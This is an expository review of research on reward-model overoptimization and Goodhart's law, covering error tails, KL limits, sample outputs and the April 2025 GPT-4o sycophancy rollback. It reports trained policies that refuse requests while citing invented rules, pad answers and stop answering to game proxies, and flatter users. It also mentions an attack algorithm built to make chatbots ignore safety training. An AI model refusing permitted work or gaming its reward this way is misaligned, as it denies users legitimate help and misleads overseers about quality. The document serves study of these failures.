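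Liu and colleagues found that gold scores kept rising when they first trained their reasoning judges on the gold judge's written reasoning, but fell as before when they skipped this step. An 8-billion-parameter judge without the step and a 4-billion-parameter judge with it agreed with the gold judge almost equally well on the test set (86.0 and 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), yet only the judge with the step produced high gold scores. The reasoning judges of Raychev and colleagues had no such reasoning to learn from, so the two studies are compatible.

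The rising gold scores did not show that the policies were getting better either. Gold scores improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. One policy, for example, had learned to refuse requests, cite an invented rule against them and praise its own refusal. The gold judge still scored such answers highly after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against this. GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training, preferred this policy's answers to those of a standard comparison model in about 90% of creative-writing tests. Gao and colleagues had thought the models of 2022 too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and had warned that their laws might break down once models could. In this case the gold curve never turned down, even though the policy was refusing requests.

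## What makes the true score fall?

In most of the measured curves, the gold score eventually falls while the proxy score keeps rising. Ordinary random error in the reward model explains why a high proxy score overstates an answer's quality, but not why stronger selection would produce worse answers. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline to extremal Goodhart. Other researchers have pointed to very large random errors, to errors that favor bad answers, and to a shortage of preference data.

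### What random error does on its own

Gao and colleagues start from a model in which the proxy score is the gold score plus noise. The noise is independent of the gold score, so good and bad answers have the same chance of a lucky error. If both follow bell curves with an average of zero, the expected gold score of an answer with a proxy score of x is

x × (variance of gold score) / (variance of gold score + variance of noise)

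With a gold variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the fraction is 1/1.25, or 0.8. A proxy score of 3 predicts a gold score of 2.4, and the other 0.6 is noise. A proxy score of 6 predicts 4.8. The gap between the two scores is regressional Goodhart. It grows as the proxy score rises, but the gold score never goes down. The formula also holds approximately for noise that stays within narrow limits, even if it doesn't follow a bell curve.

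Best-of-n sampling in this model would give these averages, where d is again the square root of the KL divergence:

| n | d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Under the formula, both scores rise almost in a straight line with d, the proxy by about 1.5 per unit and the gold score by about 1.2. The measured gold scores bent downward instead. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise in their reward models broke the formula's assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect was present.

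### Reading α and β

They chose mainly the second option and used it to interpret their fitted curves, in which α sets the initial rise of the gold score and β the later bend. Since proxy scores grow roughly in proportion to d, they take the gap between the proxy's slope and α to measure regressional Goodhart. In the example above, that gap is 0.3 and β is close to zero. They attribute most of β to extremal Goodhart. As optimization continues, the policy's answers become less like those in the reward model's training data, and the proxy score predicts the gold score less well.

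Their example is answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, even though extra words stop helping beyond some length. In other experiments with InstructGPT prompts, they had seen optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better. On this reading, the smooth decline of β as reward models get larger means that larger models are more robust to unfamiliar answers.

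No experiment in the paper separates the two effects, so this remains an interpretation. A commenter on the paper's forum announcement objected that Goodhart effects had no reason to separate so neatly. Gao, posting as leogao, replied that at least one part of regressional Goodhart, the noise that satisfies the formula's assumptions, can be separated cleanly, but he agreed that "the rest is a bit blurry".

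If a reward model rewarded length from the start, and length never helped, the proxy would rise faster than the gold score at every stage. Gao and colleagues expected this kind of causal Goodhart to look like regressional Goodhart. The gap between the proxy's slope and α can therefore include more than noise. Similarly, β measures how strongly the gold curve bends, and an extreme region is only one possible cause.

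### Random errors with heavy tails

The regressional formula assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. This assumption fails for heavy-tailed distributions, in which the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Financial returns are a standard example. Independent errors with a heavy tail can make the true score rise and then fall.

Suppose half of all answers are good, with a true score of 1, and half are bad, with a true score of 0. The proxy score is the true score plus a random error, which has the same distribution for both kinds. The table gives the average true score of the answers whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, for three error distributions: a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and a power law in which the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for x ≥ 1.

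| Proxy threshold | Bell curve | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

To pass a threshold of 100, a bad answer needs an error above 100 and a good answer needs one above 99. Under the power law, the good answer is barely more likely to pass. Under the exponential distribution, it is 2.7 times as likely to pass at every threshold from 1 upward. Under the bell curve, its advantage keeps growing as the threshold rises.

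El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved similar results for true scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, the average true score levels off, which they call weak Goodhart. With power-law errors, it rises, then drops sharply and returns to the average of the unselected population. They call this strong Goodhart, because the correlation between proxy and goal becomes negative among the top scorers. They estimate that with power-law errors and an overall correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive.

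*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) changed the terminology. It added a benign form, in which the correlation among top scorers vanishes but the true score still rises to its maximum, and reserved "strong" for cases in which the true score falls to its minimum. The power-law column above is strong by the 2024 definition but only weak by the 2025 one, because the true score ends at its starting average.

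### Unlimited reward for almost no divergence

Heavy tails also make a small KL divergence less reassuring. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a base policy's proxy rewards have a heavy tail, then for any proxy reward target and any KL divergence above zero, some policy beats the target while staying within that divergence.

The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a very high reward t and making the policy exceed it with probability c/t, while otherwise behaving as before. These rare answers add at least c to the average reward. They increase the KL divergence by roughly c/t times the logarithm of the ratio of their new probability to their old one.

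If c = 10 and rewards follow the power law from the table, then with t = 1,000 the policy's reward exceeds t 1% of the time, compared with one time in a billion before, and the divergence is about 0.15 nats. With t = 100,000, the reward exceeds t 0.01% of the time, and the divergence drops to about 0.002 nats. The average reward still rises by at least about 10. If the rewards followed the exponential distribution instead, the same gain would require a divergence of about 10 nats at either value of t.

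Kwa and colleagues also prove that a light-tailed quantity can't change much on average when the KL divergence is close to zero. If true utility is light-tailed and the errors are heavy-tailed, the policy's reward can therefore grow without limit while its true utility stays at the base policy's level. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, they prove that relaxing the KL penalty raises true utility without limit.

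A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the forum post that grew into the paper, commented that "catastrophic" is a strong word for utility returning to its starting level. A coauthor replied that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses one skill while learning another. He added that utility can't end up below its starting level when the errors are independent.

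If errors are independent of true scores, raising an answer's true score without changing its error can only raise its proxy score. Any method that just makes answers with higher proxy scores more likely must therefore favor better answers at least slightly. If such a method pushes a gold score below the base policy's, independent errors can't be the explanation, however heavy their tails.

### Are the errors in real reward models heavy-tailed?

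Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They gave both models 30,000 sequences of random tokens and also had Starling score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for the Llama texts roughly followed a bell curve, as did the smaller model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify.

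Because random sampling rarely reaches the far end of a distribution, the researchers also searched directly for token sequences with very high rewards. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the Llama texts. The Llama model would produce it with probability about e^−1340. A policy that used it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the base policy and would gain only about 0.02 in average reward. In the theorem, by contrast, a policy can gain unlimited average reward while staying close to the base policy.

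In these tests, the researchers could search only a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences. They measured the rewards but not the errors, so a light-tailed reward could in principle be the sum of a heavy-tailed error and a heavy-tailed true score that cancel out. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models might have heavier tails than the open ones.

Gao and colleagues' proxy curves make this last possibility unlikely. If proxy scores followed the power law above, the average best-of-n score would roughly quadruple between n = 1,000 and n = 60,000. The measured scores grew roughly in proportion to d, which implies a rise of only about 30% over that range.

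Gold scores also fall when the proxy has a fixed maximum and so can't have an unlimited tail of high scores. The judges that Liu and colleagues trained could give at most 9 points. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which gives scores as percentages, reports a decline with rubrics, which are lists of written criteria. In its medical experiment, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240. By step 600 it had declined, while the proxy score had risen to 72% and the gap between them had widened from 29 to 44 points. In a science experiment, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

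A version of the explanation can still hold when scores have a fixed maximum. A rare mistake worth 9 points out of 9 can outweigh all real differences between answers, much as a heavy-tailed error would. But heavy tails are no longer needed to explain the decline. Kwa and colleagues themselves think the gold scores fall because the errors are not independent of true utility.

### Errors that favor worse answers

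Dependence means that the size or direction of an error is related to how good the answer is. In the example with good and bad answers, suppose the chance of an error above x is still 1/x³ for good answers but is 1/x² for bad ones. The average true score is 0.80 at a threshold of 2, but it falls to 0.12 at 10 and 0.01 at 100, far below the starting value of 0.50. Bad answers have more large errors, so they get almost all of the highest proxy scores.

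El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the loss can be unlimited. In their construction, the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the true score. They differ only in their tail, which is thickest for the worst outcomes. Checking the average and variance of a reward model's errors would therefore not reveal this risk.

The true score can also fall without heavy tails if the error depends on the true score. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true scores follow a standard bell curve. Answers with true scores between −1 and 1 have errors drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers have no error.

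| Answers selected | Errors on every answer | Errors only between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy score of at least 1 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Proxy score of at least 3 | 0.81 | 0.34 |

Removing the errors from the proxy scores of the best and worst answers improves mild selection but worsens strong selection. An excellent answer with an accurate score of 2 loses to a mediocre one whose error raises its score to 3. The chosen answers are extreme only in their proxy scores.

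Dependence between the true score and the error doesn't always make the true score rise and then fall. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that if the two follow a joint bell curve, and the true score varies more than the error, the outcome is benign even when they are correlated. In any joint bell curve, the average true score changes with the proxy score along a straight line. That line can slope up or down, but a peak requires a relationship that bends.

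A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* thought independent errors were implausible, because proxies tend to work in the ordinary situations for which people chose them and fail in others, which would produce a bend. A co-author of the post wrote that it modeled only regressional Goodhart, and that extremal Goodhart was more important overall.

The true score can also fall because of an ordinary-looking mistake. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a system that recommends content to a user, whose stated preferences drift toward whatever they have already consumed. The measure used to choose the system underestimated this drift. Over 100,000 random settings of the system, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. The best setting had a true score of 56,539. The setting ranked highest by the measure scored 61,099 on it but had a true score of 986.

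The two settings were not far apart. The number that controls how strongly the system reacts to the user was 0.31 in the best setting and 0.19 in the chosen one. About two thirds of the random settings lay between 0.05 and 20, so neither was unusual. El-Mhamdi and Hoang stress that such a simple simulation isn't compelling evidence about practice. Still, it shows that a measure can fail badly at its maximum even when the solution isn't extreme. *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, connects failures of this general sort to causes that a model ignores, such as a hidden factor that confounds the proxy and the goal.

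A proxy that rarely gives very high scores can overestimate an answer by a huge amount only if the answer's true score is very low, which is one reason to expect the largest errors on bad answers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang speculate that the danger may then depend on whether the true score has a longer tail on the good or the bad side. Aouad and colleagues examined the gold scores of 8,192 answers per prompt and found a longer tail on the bad side for all four prompts they tested, but four prompts are too few to settle the question.

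### Why errors at the top matter most

A proxy's error about an answer affects the outcome only if selection reaches that answer. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) proves this for policies optimized under a KL constraint, with a formula in which errors about high-value answers have an exponentially larger effect than errors about low-value ones. When the proxy is inaccurate in the high-reward region, performance can look acceptable at a small KL divergence and then collapse as the divergence grows.

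Best-of-n shows the same pattern. Suppose an answer's true score is its position in the ranking, from 0 to 1. The proxy ranks all answers correctly except the top 1% by proxy score, which are average answers with a true score of 0.5 each.

| n | Chance of choosing from the faulty 1% | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.86 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.50 |

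The proxy is the same in every row, and 99% of its ranking is sound. Stronger selection changes only how often the chosen answer comes from the faulty 1%. That is enough to make the true score rise and then fall. If the faulty 1% had a true score of 0.2, the true score of the chosen answer would end up well below where it started.

### Running out of information

A policy can also stop improving because nobody has collected enough data to identify better answers. Aouad and colleagues asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support, however cleverly one uses them. In their model, true scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL budget in nats, and p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. They prove that no policy can gain more than

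σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

A KL budget of K nats limits the gain to σ√(2K), because moving further up a bell curve requires ever rarer answers. The gain is at most 2 standard deviations with 2 nats, and 4 with 8 nats.

The other part comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about the rest, so the best estimate for each remaining answer is the average. The policy can at best pick the best suitable answer among those compared, and the expected maximum of many bell-curve scores grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. If every answer suited every prompt, 600 comparisons would limit the gain to 3.8 standard deviations and 300,000 would limit it to 5.2, an increase of just over a third for 500 times as much data.

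With 600 comparisons, the data set the tighter limit once K exceeds about 7.1 nats. Above that, a larger KL budget doesn't raise the limit, even if all the labels are correct. Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and policies that come within a constant factor of the limit, for both perfect and noisy labels.

In this theory, the true score levels off but doesn't fall. The proofs use an ideal proxy, which gives each answer its expected true score given the comparisons. Any answer that the comparisons don't cover gets an average score, so a policy gains nothing by choosing one. With this proxy, a policy's average true score equals its average proxy score, so raising the proxy score can't lower the true score.

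A trained neural network has no such safeguard. Suppose a policy can choose among 10 answers with known scores and a million unfamiliar ones, and that true scores follow a standard bell curve. The best of the 10 would score about 1.5 on average, and a policy using the ideal proxy would choose it. If a network instead gave the unfamiliar answers arbitrary scores, spread as widely as true scores but unrelated to them, the highest would be about 4.9. The policy would choose that answer, whose true score would be 0 on average. Missing information is enough to stop the true score from improving, but the score falls only if the proxy is also too confident about unfamiliar answers.

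To test their law, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 per prompt. On 128 new prompts, they tried best-of-n up to n = 8,192 (about 8 nats) and an idealized form of KL-regularized reinforcement learning. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score reached at any amount of optimization.

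These peaks grew roughly as the square root of log M. With perfect labels and best-of-n, the law explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy, 98.9% for the middle one and 97.2% for the largest. The researchers also trained the two smaller proxies on noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's preference. For those proxies, the law explained 95.1% and 96.3% of the variation.

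The exact shape is less certain than these figures suggest. For the smallest proxy, a plain log M fitted almost as well with perfect labels (99.0%) and slightly better with noisy ones (95.4%). Each fit used ten dataset sizes, over which log M only doubles, so the square root of log M is hard to distinguish from log M itself. The results do clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root.

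Aouad and colleagues fitted only the highest point of each curve, so their law would fit just as well whether gold scores then fell or leveled off. They describe no fall in their discussion, and their theory predicts none for an ideal proxy. The law helps to explain why improvement stops where it does, but it doesn't account for the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

### Which explanations need an extreme region?

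The answer depends on whether "extreme" refers to the proxy score, the size of the error or the kind of answer.

| Explanation | Gold score under strong selection | Needs a special region of answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Light-tailed independent errors | Keeps rising or reaches a plateau | No |
| Heavy-tailed independent errors | Can rise, then return toward the base policy's level | No, only extreme errors |
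| Larger errors on worse answers | Can fall below the base policy's level | No |
| A proxy that fails among its own top scorers | Falls if those answers are worse | Yes, the top of the ranking |
| A boundary of the possible policies, as in Karwowski and colleagues' geometry | Can fall after the path turns | Yes, the boundary |
| Too few comparisons, with an ideal proxy | Levels off | No |

The best-of-n curves meet the basic condition for extremal Goodhart because the proxy tracks quality at ordinary scores but the gold score falls at high proxy scores, even though best-of-n only selects among samples. Heavy-tailed independent errors would also meet this condition, but the measured proxy scores show little sign of them. The most likely explanation is that the reward models' errors depend on the kind of answer and that some of the worst overestimates are at the top of the ranking. Gao and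 colleagues' label is reasonable if "extremal" means extreme proxy scores.

The phrase "out of distribution" needs qualifying for best-of-n, which leads to answers that the training data cover thinly, but not to an entirely new kind of answer. The proxies' 90,000 training comparisons covered up to 180,000 of the policy's answers. About 180 of these should be in the top thousandth for their prompts, roughly where best-of-1,000 makes its choice, and about three should be in the top 60,000th. Reinforcement learning can go further because it can make very rare answers common.

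In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue from the mathematics that a negative relation between proxy and goal is plausibly the default under strong optimization, because real errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. They are right that independence is a narrow condition and that actual reward models probably violate it. But only some forms of dependence make the true score fall, so the theorems can't establish a default without evidence about the errors.

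Their other claim, that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, is stronger. Gao and colleagues could predict the gold score's peak for reward models of different sizes, but only after measuring gold scores for similar models. The peak can't be found from the proxy score alone, because the proxy score rises both before and after it.

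## What do the highest-scoring outputs look like?

A falling gold score doesn't show whether the outputs are the strange extremes that edge instantiation predicts. When reading the outputs themselves, it helps to check whether some feature, such as length, has reached a limit, whether the output gets its high score in a way the designers never had in mind, and whether a person would find it alien.

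Molecular smiley faces meet all three tests, but many outputs meet only one or two. If a question asks for one word, a one-word answer is at a limit, but it is exactly what the designers wanted. A flattering answer may be unintended but still sound like something a friend would say. Researchers can usually measure whether an output is at a limit, but strangeness is a matter of judgment, so it helps to see the actual text.

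### Thirty thousand answers to a riddle

The paper by Gao and colleagues includes sample answers to only one question: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The traditional answer is a sponge. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy generated the candidate answers, and a 12-million-parameter proxy reward model selected among them.

| n | Chosen answer, in brief | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
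| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 and 10,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

None of these answers is at an obvious limit. The longest comes from n = 1, before any selection, and all the others are a single sentence or less. The tornado answer is bad and the proxy overrated it, but a careless person might make the same kind of mistake. Going from 100 candidates to 30,000 added only 0.06 to the proxy score.

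For this riddle, the largest n also has the best gold score, so the example doesn't show the overoptimization that appears in averages over many questions. The gold score is also doubtful, since it rates the pothole answer slightly above the sponge answer, and most people would prefer the sponge.

A reader of the paper's forum announcement asked whether stronger optimization had changed the character of the answers. leogao pointed to this example and added that "we didn't do a lot of qualitative analysis". The best-known overoptimization curves therefore come with very little evidence about what the policies were writing. One riddle can't show that the answers stayed ordinary in general, and it is no evidence about the reinforcement-learning runs.

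### Eight summaries from an over-optimized policy

An earlier OpenAI project produced much stranger text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). Their main policy wrote clear summaries, and labelers gave 45% of them the top mark for overall quality, compared with 23% of the summaries written by the posters themselves.

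The researchers also optimized a series of policies against an earlier reward model, weakening the KL penalty to make the optimization progressively stronger. People then compared the policies' summaries with the human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Gao and colleagues later measured the same rise and fall, using a gold reward model in place of human judges.

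The paper prints eight summaries from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 nats. One concerns a landlord who has left a fridge broken for a month. It begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" The rest complains about the effect on the lease, with more misspellings, and ends with swearing and "pls halp". The other seven cover topics such as gymnastics, scars and a roommate's rent, but follow nearly the same template. All eight contain the phrase "negatively effecting", a misspelling of "thoughtwise" and the same insult.

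These summaries are clearly unintended, and most people would find them bizarre. Stiennon and colleagues note that they are long and poor but still give the rough gist of each post, so they are not completely alien. Sometimes even the gist is unreliable. In one post, a person lost a job almost a year ago and can't find the motivation to look for another, but the summary describes a "kid" who puts off job hunting for medical reasons.

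The template may exaggerate the features of a good summary. People who post on these forums often want advice, so a useful summary includes who is causing the problem, what the writer has tried and what help they need. The over-optimized summaries include something for each of these, whether or not it fits the post. Length probably played a part too. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, the project's 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, while other people chose it 76% of the time.

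A KL divergence of 250 nats over 48 tokens is about 5.2 nats per token, so a typical token was around 180 times as probable as it had been under the original policy. Best-of-n would need roughly 10^109 samples to reach the same divergence, whereas best-of-30,000 reaches 9.3 nats. KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods, but with a gap this large, it isn't surprising that the summaries look strange and the riddle answers don't.

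### The best word and the best string

Neither of these experiments found the highest-scoring text possible, but a direct search can find it for very short answers. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2, including fragments of computer code, emoji and unusual blank spaces.

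The highest-scoring tokens were mostly warm, positive words. A reward model with 2 billion parameters scored "LOVE" highest, at 4.6, followed by "felicity" and several more versions of "love". Among the tokens that all ten models share, this model's average score was −5.3 with a standard deviation of 1.4, so "LOVE" was about seven standard deviations above average. A model with 3 billion parameters scored "freedom" highest, and its lowest-scoring tokens were mostly scraps of code. A very ordinary answer can evidently get an extremely high score, even when the search covers every option.

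The 2-billion-parameter model gave an oddly high score to "sonder", a word invented in 2012 for the realization that every passerby has a life as vivid as one's own. The model also scored "sonder" highly as an answer to what the worst thing ever is, so the score may have little to do with the question. More troublingly, words for minority groups were among the lowest-scoring tokens, probably because they often appear in the rejected answers of the training data.

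In another test, Christian and colleagues had the ten models rank more than 7,000 people, things and concepts from Wikipedia pages as candidates for the greatest thing ever. Five models put "Unconditional love" first, one put "Sports bra" first, and another put *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds and mathematics. Visitors to a ranking website had placed "Universe" at the top of the same list, but its average rank across the models was 320th. "Sports bra" is an odd result that the reward model's developers surely didn't intend, but a sports bra is a familiar object, and none of its properties are extreme.

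Longer answers are too numerous to check one by one. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 17 quadrillion three-token strings. To search them, Christian and colleagues used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm originally developed to find text that makes chatbots ignore their safety training. It starts from some string and repeatedly replaces tokens, keeping the number of tokens fixed and using the reward model's gradients to suggest replacements that should raise the score.

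The searches used the same 2-billion-parameter reward model that had favored "LOVE". The highest-scoring three-token output was "LIFE" with a full stop and a pair of asterisks, which scored 9.4, almost five points above the best single token. When the output could be longer and the question no longer asked for one word, the algorithm found "Ultimate answer & undervalued: ** authentic Love.** Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" For a question about the worst thing ever, it found a string that opens with "PHD HERE" and ends with "This famous response WINS!"

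That last string is much closer to edge instantiation than the single words are. Nobody trained a reward model to favor answers that include a claim to a doctorate and a declaration of victory. The text is strange, although each fragment resembles something that might please a reader, such as expertise, warmth or confidence. The same reward model's best-scoring outputs became stranger as the search had more options, as Yudkowsky's hypothesis predicts.

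The evidence is thin because it comes from a handful of searches against one small reward model. The algorithm also doesn't guarantee a maximum, so there may be higher-scoring strings that look quite different. Christian and colleagues suggest that the lack of grammar probably distinguishes these strings from the output of a language model trained on the same scores, because such a model starts out fluent. But the summaries produced by the policy that Stiennon and colleagues trained show that a model can lose its fluency under enough optimization.

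### At the limit, but normal to read

An output can also be at a limit without looking strange. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. Their proxy was a fixed formula instead of a learned reward model, and it ignored whether the answer was correct. It counted citations, legal jargon and words, then converted each count to the number of standard deviations above or below the model's average before this training, capped at three in either direction. The score was a weighted sum of these values, with weights of 1 for citations, 0.7 for jargon and 0.3 for length.

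During reinforcement learning, the proxy score rose from about −0.5 to 1.7. The average response grew from 136 tokens near the start to 250 in the second half of training, and by the end it was exactly 256 tokens, the maximum the setup allowed. The instructions required the model to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", but on 320 test questions the share of responses that did so fell from 90% to 11%.

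Sahoo and Shenk defined the true reward as 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. It hardly moved, and the test results show why:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.10 |
| After training | 7% | 4% | 89% | 0.03 |

The untrained model was barely better than chance, so it lost nearly as many points as it gained. When it almost entirely stopped answering, most of those gains and losses disappeared, and the true reward stayed nearly flat. Someone who looked only at the true reward would have missed the change in the model's outputs.

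The paper's example is a question about a contract, and the right answer is yes. Before training, the model's whole response was "Answer: Yes". After training, it wrote 203 words, starting with an explanation of what happens when one clause of a contract is invalid, but it never answered the question. The explanation is clear and sounds professional. Hardly anyone would call the response alien, although it is close to a hard limit on length and earns its score in an unintended way.

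It is also far from the proxy's maximum. A response with three standard deviations' worth of both citations and jargon, and as many words as would fit, would have scored about 5.5. The trained model's responses had reached the length limit but still averaged only 0.6 citations and 1.1 jargon terms.

Sahoo and Shenk describe refusing to commit as the optimal response to a proxy like theirs, but their proof shows only that the proxy neither rewards nor directly penalizes answering. A long response that ends with "Answer: Yes" gets the same proxy score as an equally long one with the same features and no answer. They acknowledge a simpler possible explanation, which is that responses may have hit the 256-token limit before reaching the answer line, because the score kept rising with length beyond that limit. Testing the trained model with a higher token limit would settle this.

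One case involving real users meets only the criterion that the behavior was unintended. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update included several changes, one of which added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings can favor agreeable answers.

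The small group of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, and OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reaction, and later called that decision wrong. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Flattery is easy to recognize and isn't an extreme kind of output. The model's answers were appealing enough to make the proxy's error hard to notice, whereas anyone could have rejected "pls halp" at a glance. The cause is less certain here than in the experiments, because OpenAI changed several things at once and describes its explanation as an early assessment.

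### If a system can learn faces, can it learn values?

One objection to edge instantiation is that modern AI systems produce mostly ordinary outputs. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile. If someone wrote them down but forgot boredom, for example, the result might be a future in which one perfect moment repeats forever. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. But AI systems that learn from photographs don't leave out the nose. Grace wrote that almost none of the faces on a face-generating website were obviously misshapen, though one was made of neon green goo.

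Grace compares leaving out boredom to the mistake a child makes when drawing a face from memory. A person who writes down human values from memory may well forget something important, while a system that learns from many examples includes everything but gets it slightly wrong. Grace suggests that if AI learned human values as well as it has learned faces, it might carry them out better than people do.

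Some AI safety researchers answered that a face generator produces typical faces and doesn't look for the most face-like image possible. The website's generator learned by competing with a discriminator, a second network that scores how real an image looks. These researchers expect that adjusting an image's pixels to maximize the discriminator's score would produce something horrible.

Even when a model is perfectly accurate, its highest-scoring output can differ from its typical outputs. Suppose a coin comes up heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. A typical result has about 60 heads, but the most probable single sequence is all heads. That sequence is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. Because there are so many mixed sequences, a simulator of the coin would almost never produce all heads, while a program that searched for the most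 probable sequence would always produce it.

Grace's defenders replied that nobody uses face generators to find the most face-like image, and that a system that learned to make plans in the same way would produce normal plans. The critics answered that imitation won't produce plans much better than the examples, so developers who want better ones will have to favor high scores. One participant pointed out that some planning systems have a setting for how strongly a score guides the plan. Turning it up raises the plans' predicted value but makes them increasingly unrealistic.

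The experiments on reward models give both sides some support. The single-word search truly maximized a learned score and usually found something sensible, which favors Grace. The longer strings favor the critics, and so do the summaries, because of how the face generator was trained. As the generator learned to score well, the discriminator kept learning from its latest images, so any trick soon stopped working. A critic predicted that freezing the discriminator and continuing to train the generator would produce weird, nonhuman faces. Stiennon and colleagues did much the same with text when they kept optimizing a policy against a fixed reward model.

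Another weakness of the analogy is that people are excellent judges of faces but much poorer judges of advice and plans. The people checking the results would never accept a face with a missing nose, but the sycophantic update passed their checks with good ratings.

Best-of-n falls between generating and maximizing because it picks the highest-scoring answer only from those the base policy has generated. If the base policy produces a bizarre kind of answer once in a billion tries, there is about a 0.003% chance of finding one among 30,000 candidates, however highly the proxy would score it. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit because it can make rare answers common.

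## How severe is the measured failure compared with the predicted one?

Suppose the base policy's answers have an average gold score of 0, and optimization raises the average to 1 before further optimization lowers it to 0.7. The developers optimized too much, but their policy is still much better than the base policy. If the average had fallen to −0.2, they would have done better not to optimize at all. Either result would be far less severe than the predicted failure, in which the galaxy is filled with molecular smiley faces.

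It helps to separate three levels of failure:

- Lost gains: the policy is worse than the best one reached along the way, but still better than the base policy.
- Net harm: the policy is worse than the base policy.
- Catastrophe: the system destroys much of what people already had.

The experiments on reward models have mostly found lost gains, while the examples of edge instantiation that worry people most are catastrophes.

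### How far the scores fell

Gao and colleagues describe gold scores that rise and later decline, but they don't name any proxy in the text whose gold score fell below the base policy's. Later studies also tend to report the drop from the peak. In *Rubric Dropout*'s science experiment, the gold score of an 8-billion-parameter model fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% after 600 training steps. Late in training, the model's answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. The model lost almost a third of its peak score, but training did net harm only if the model started above about 46%.

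Optimization sometimes leaves a model worse than it was at the start. The average true reward of Sahoo and Shenk's legal model fell from 0.10 to 0.03, though the difference is small. Stiennon and colleagues printed summaries full of misspellings and insults, which are surely worse than the plain ones the same model wrote before optimization. Optimizing a proxy can also do harm from the start, without first producing any gains.

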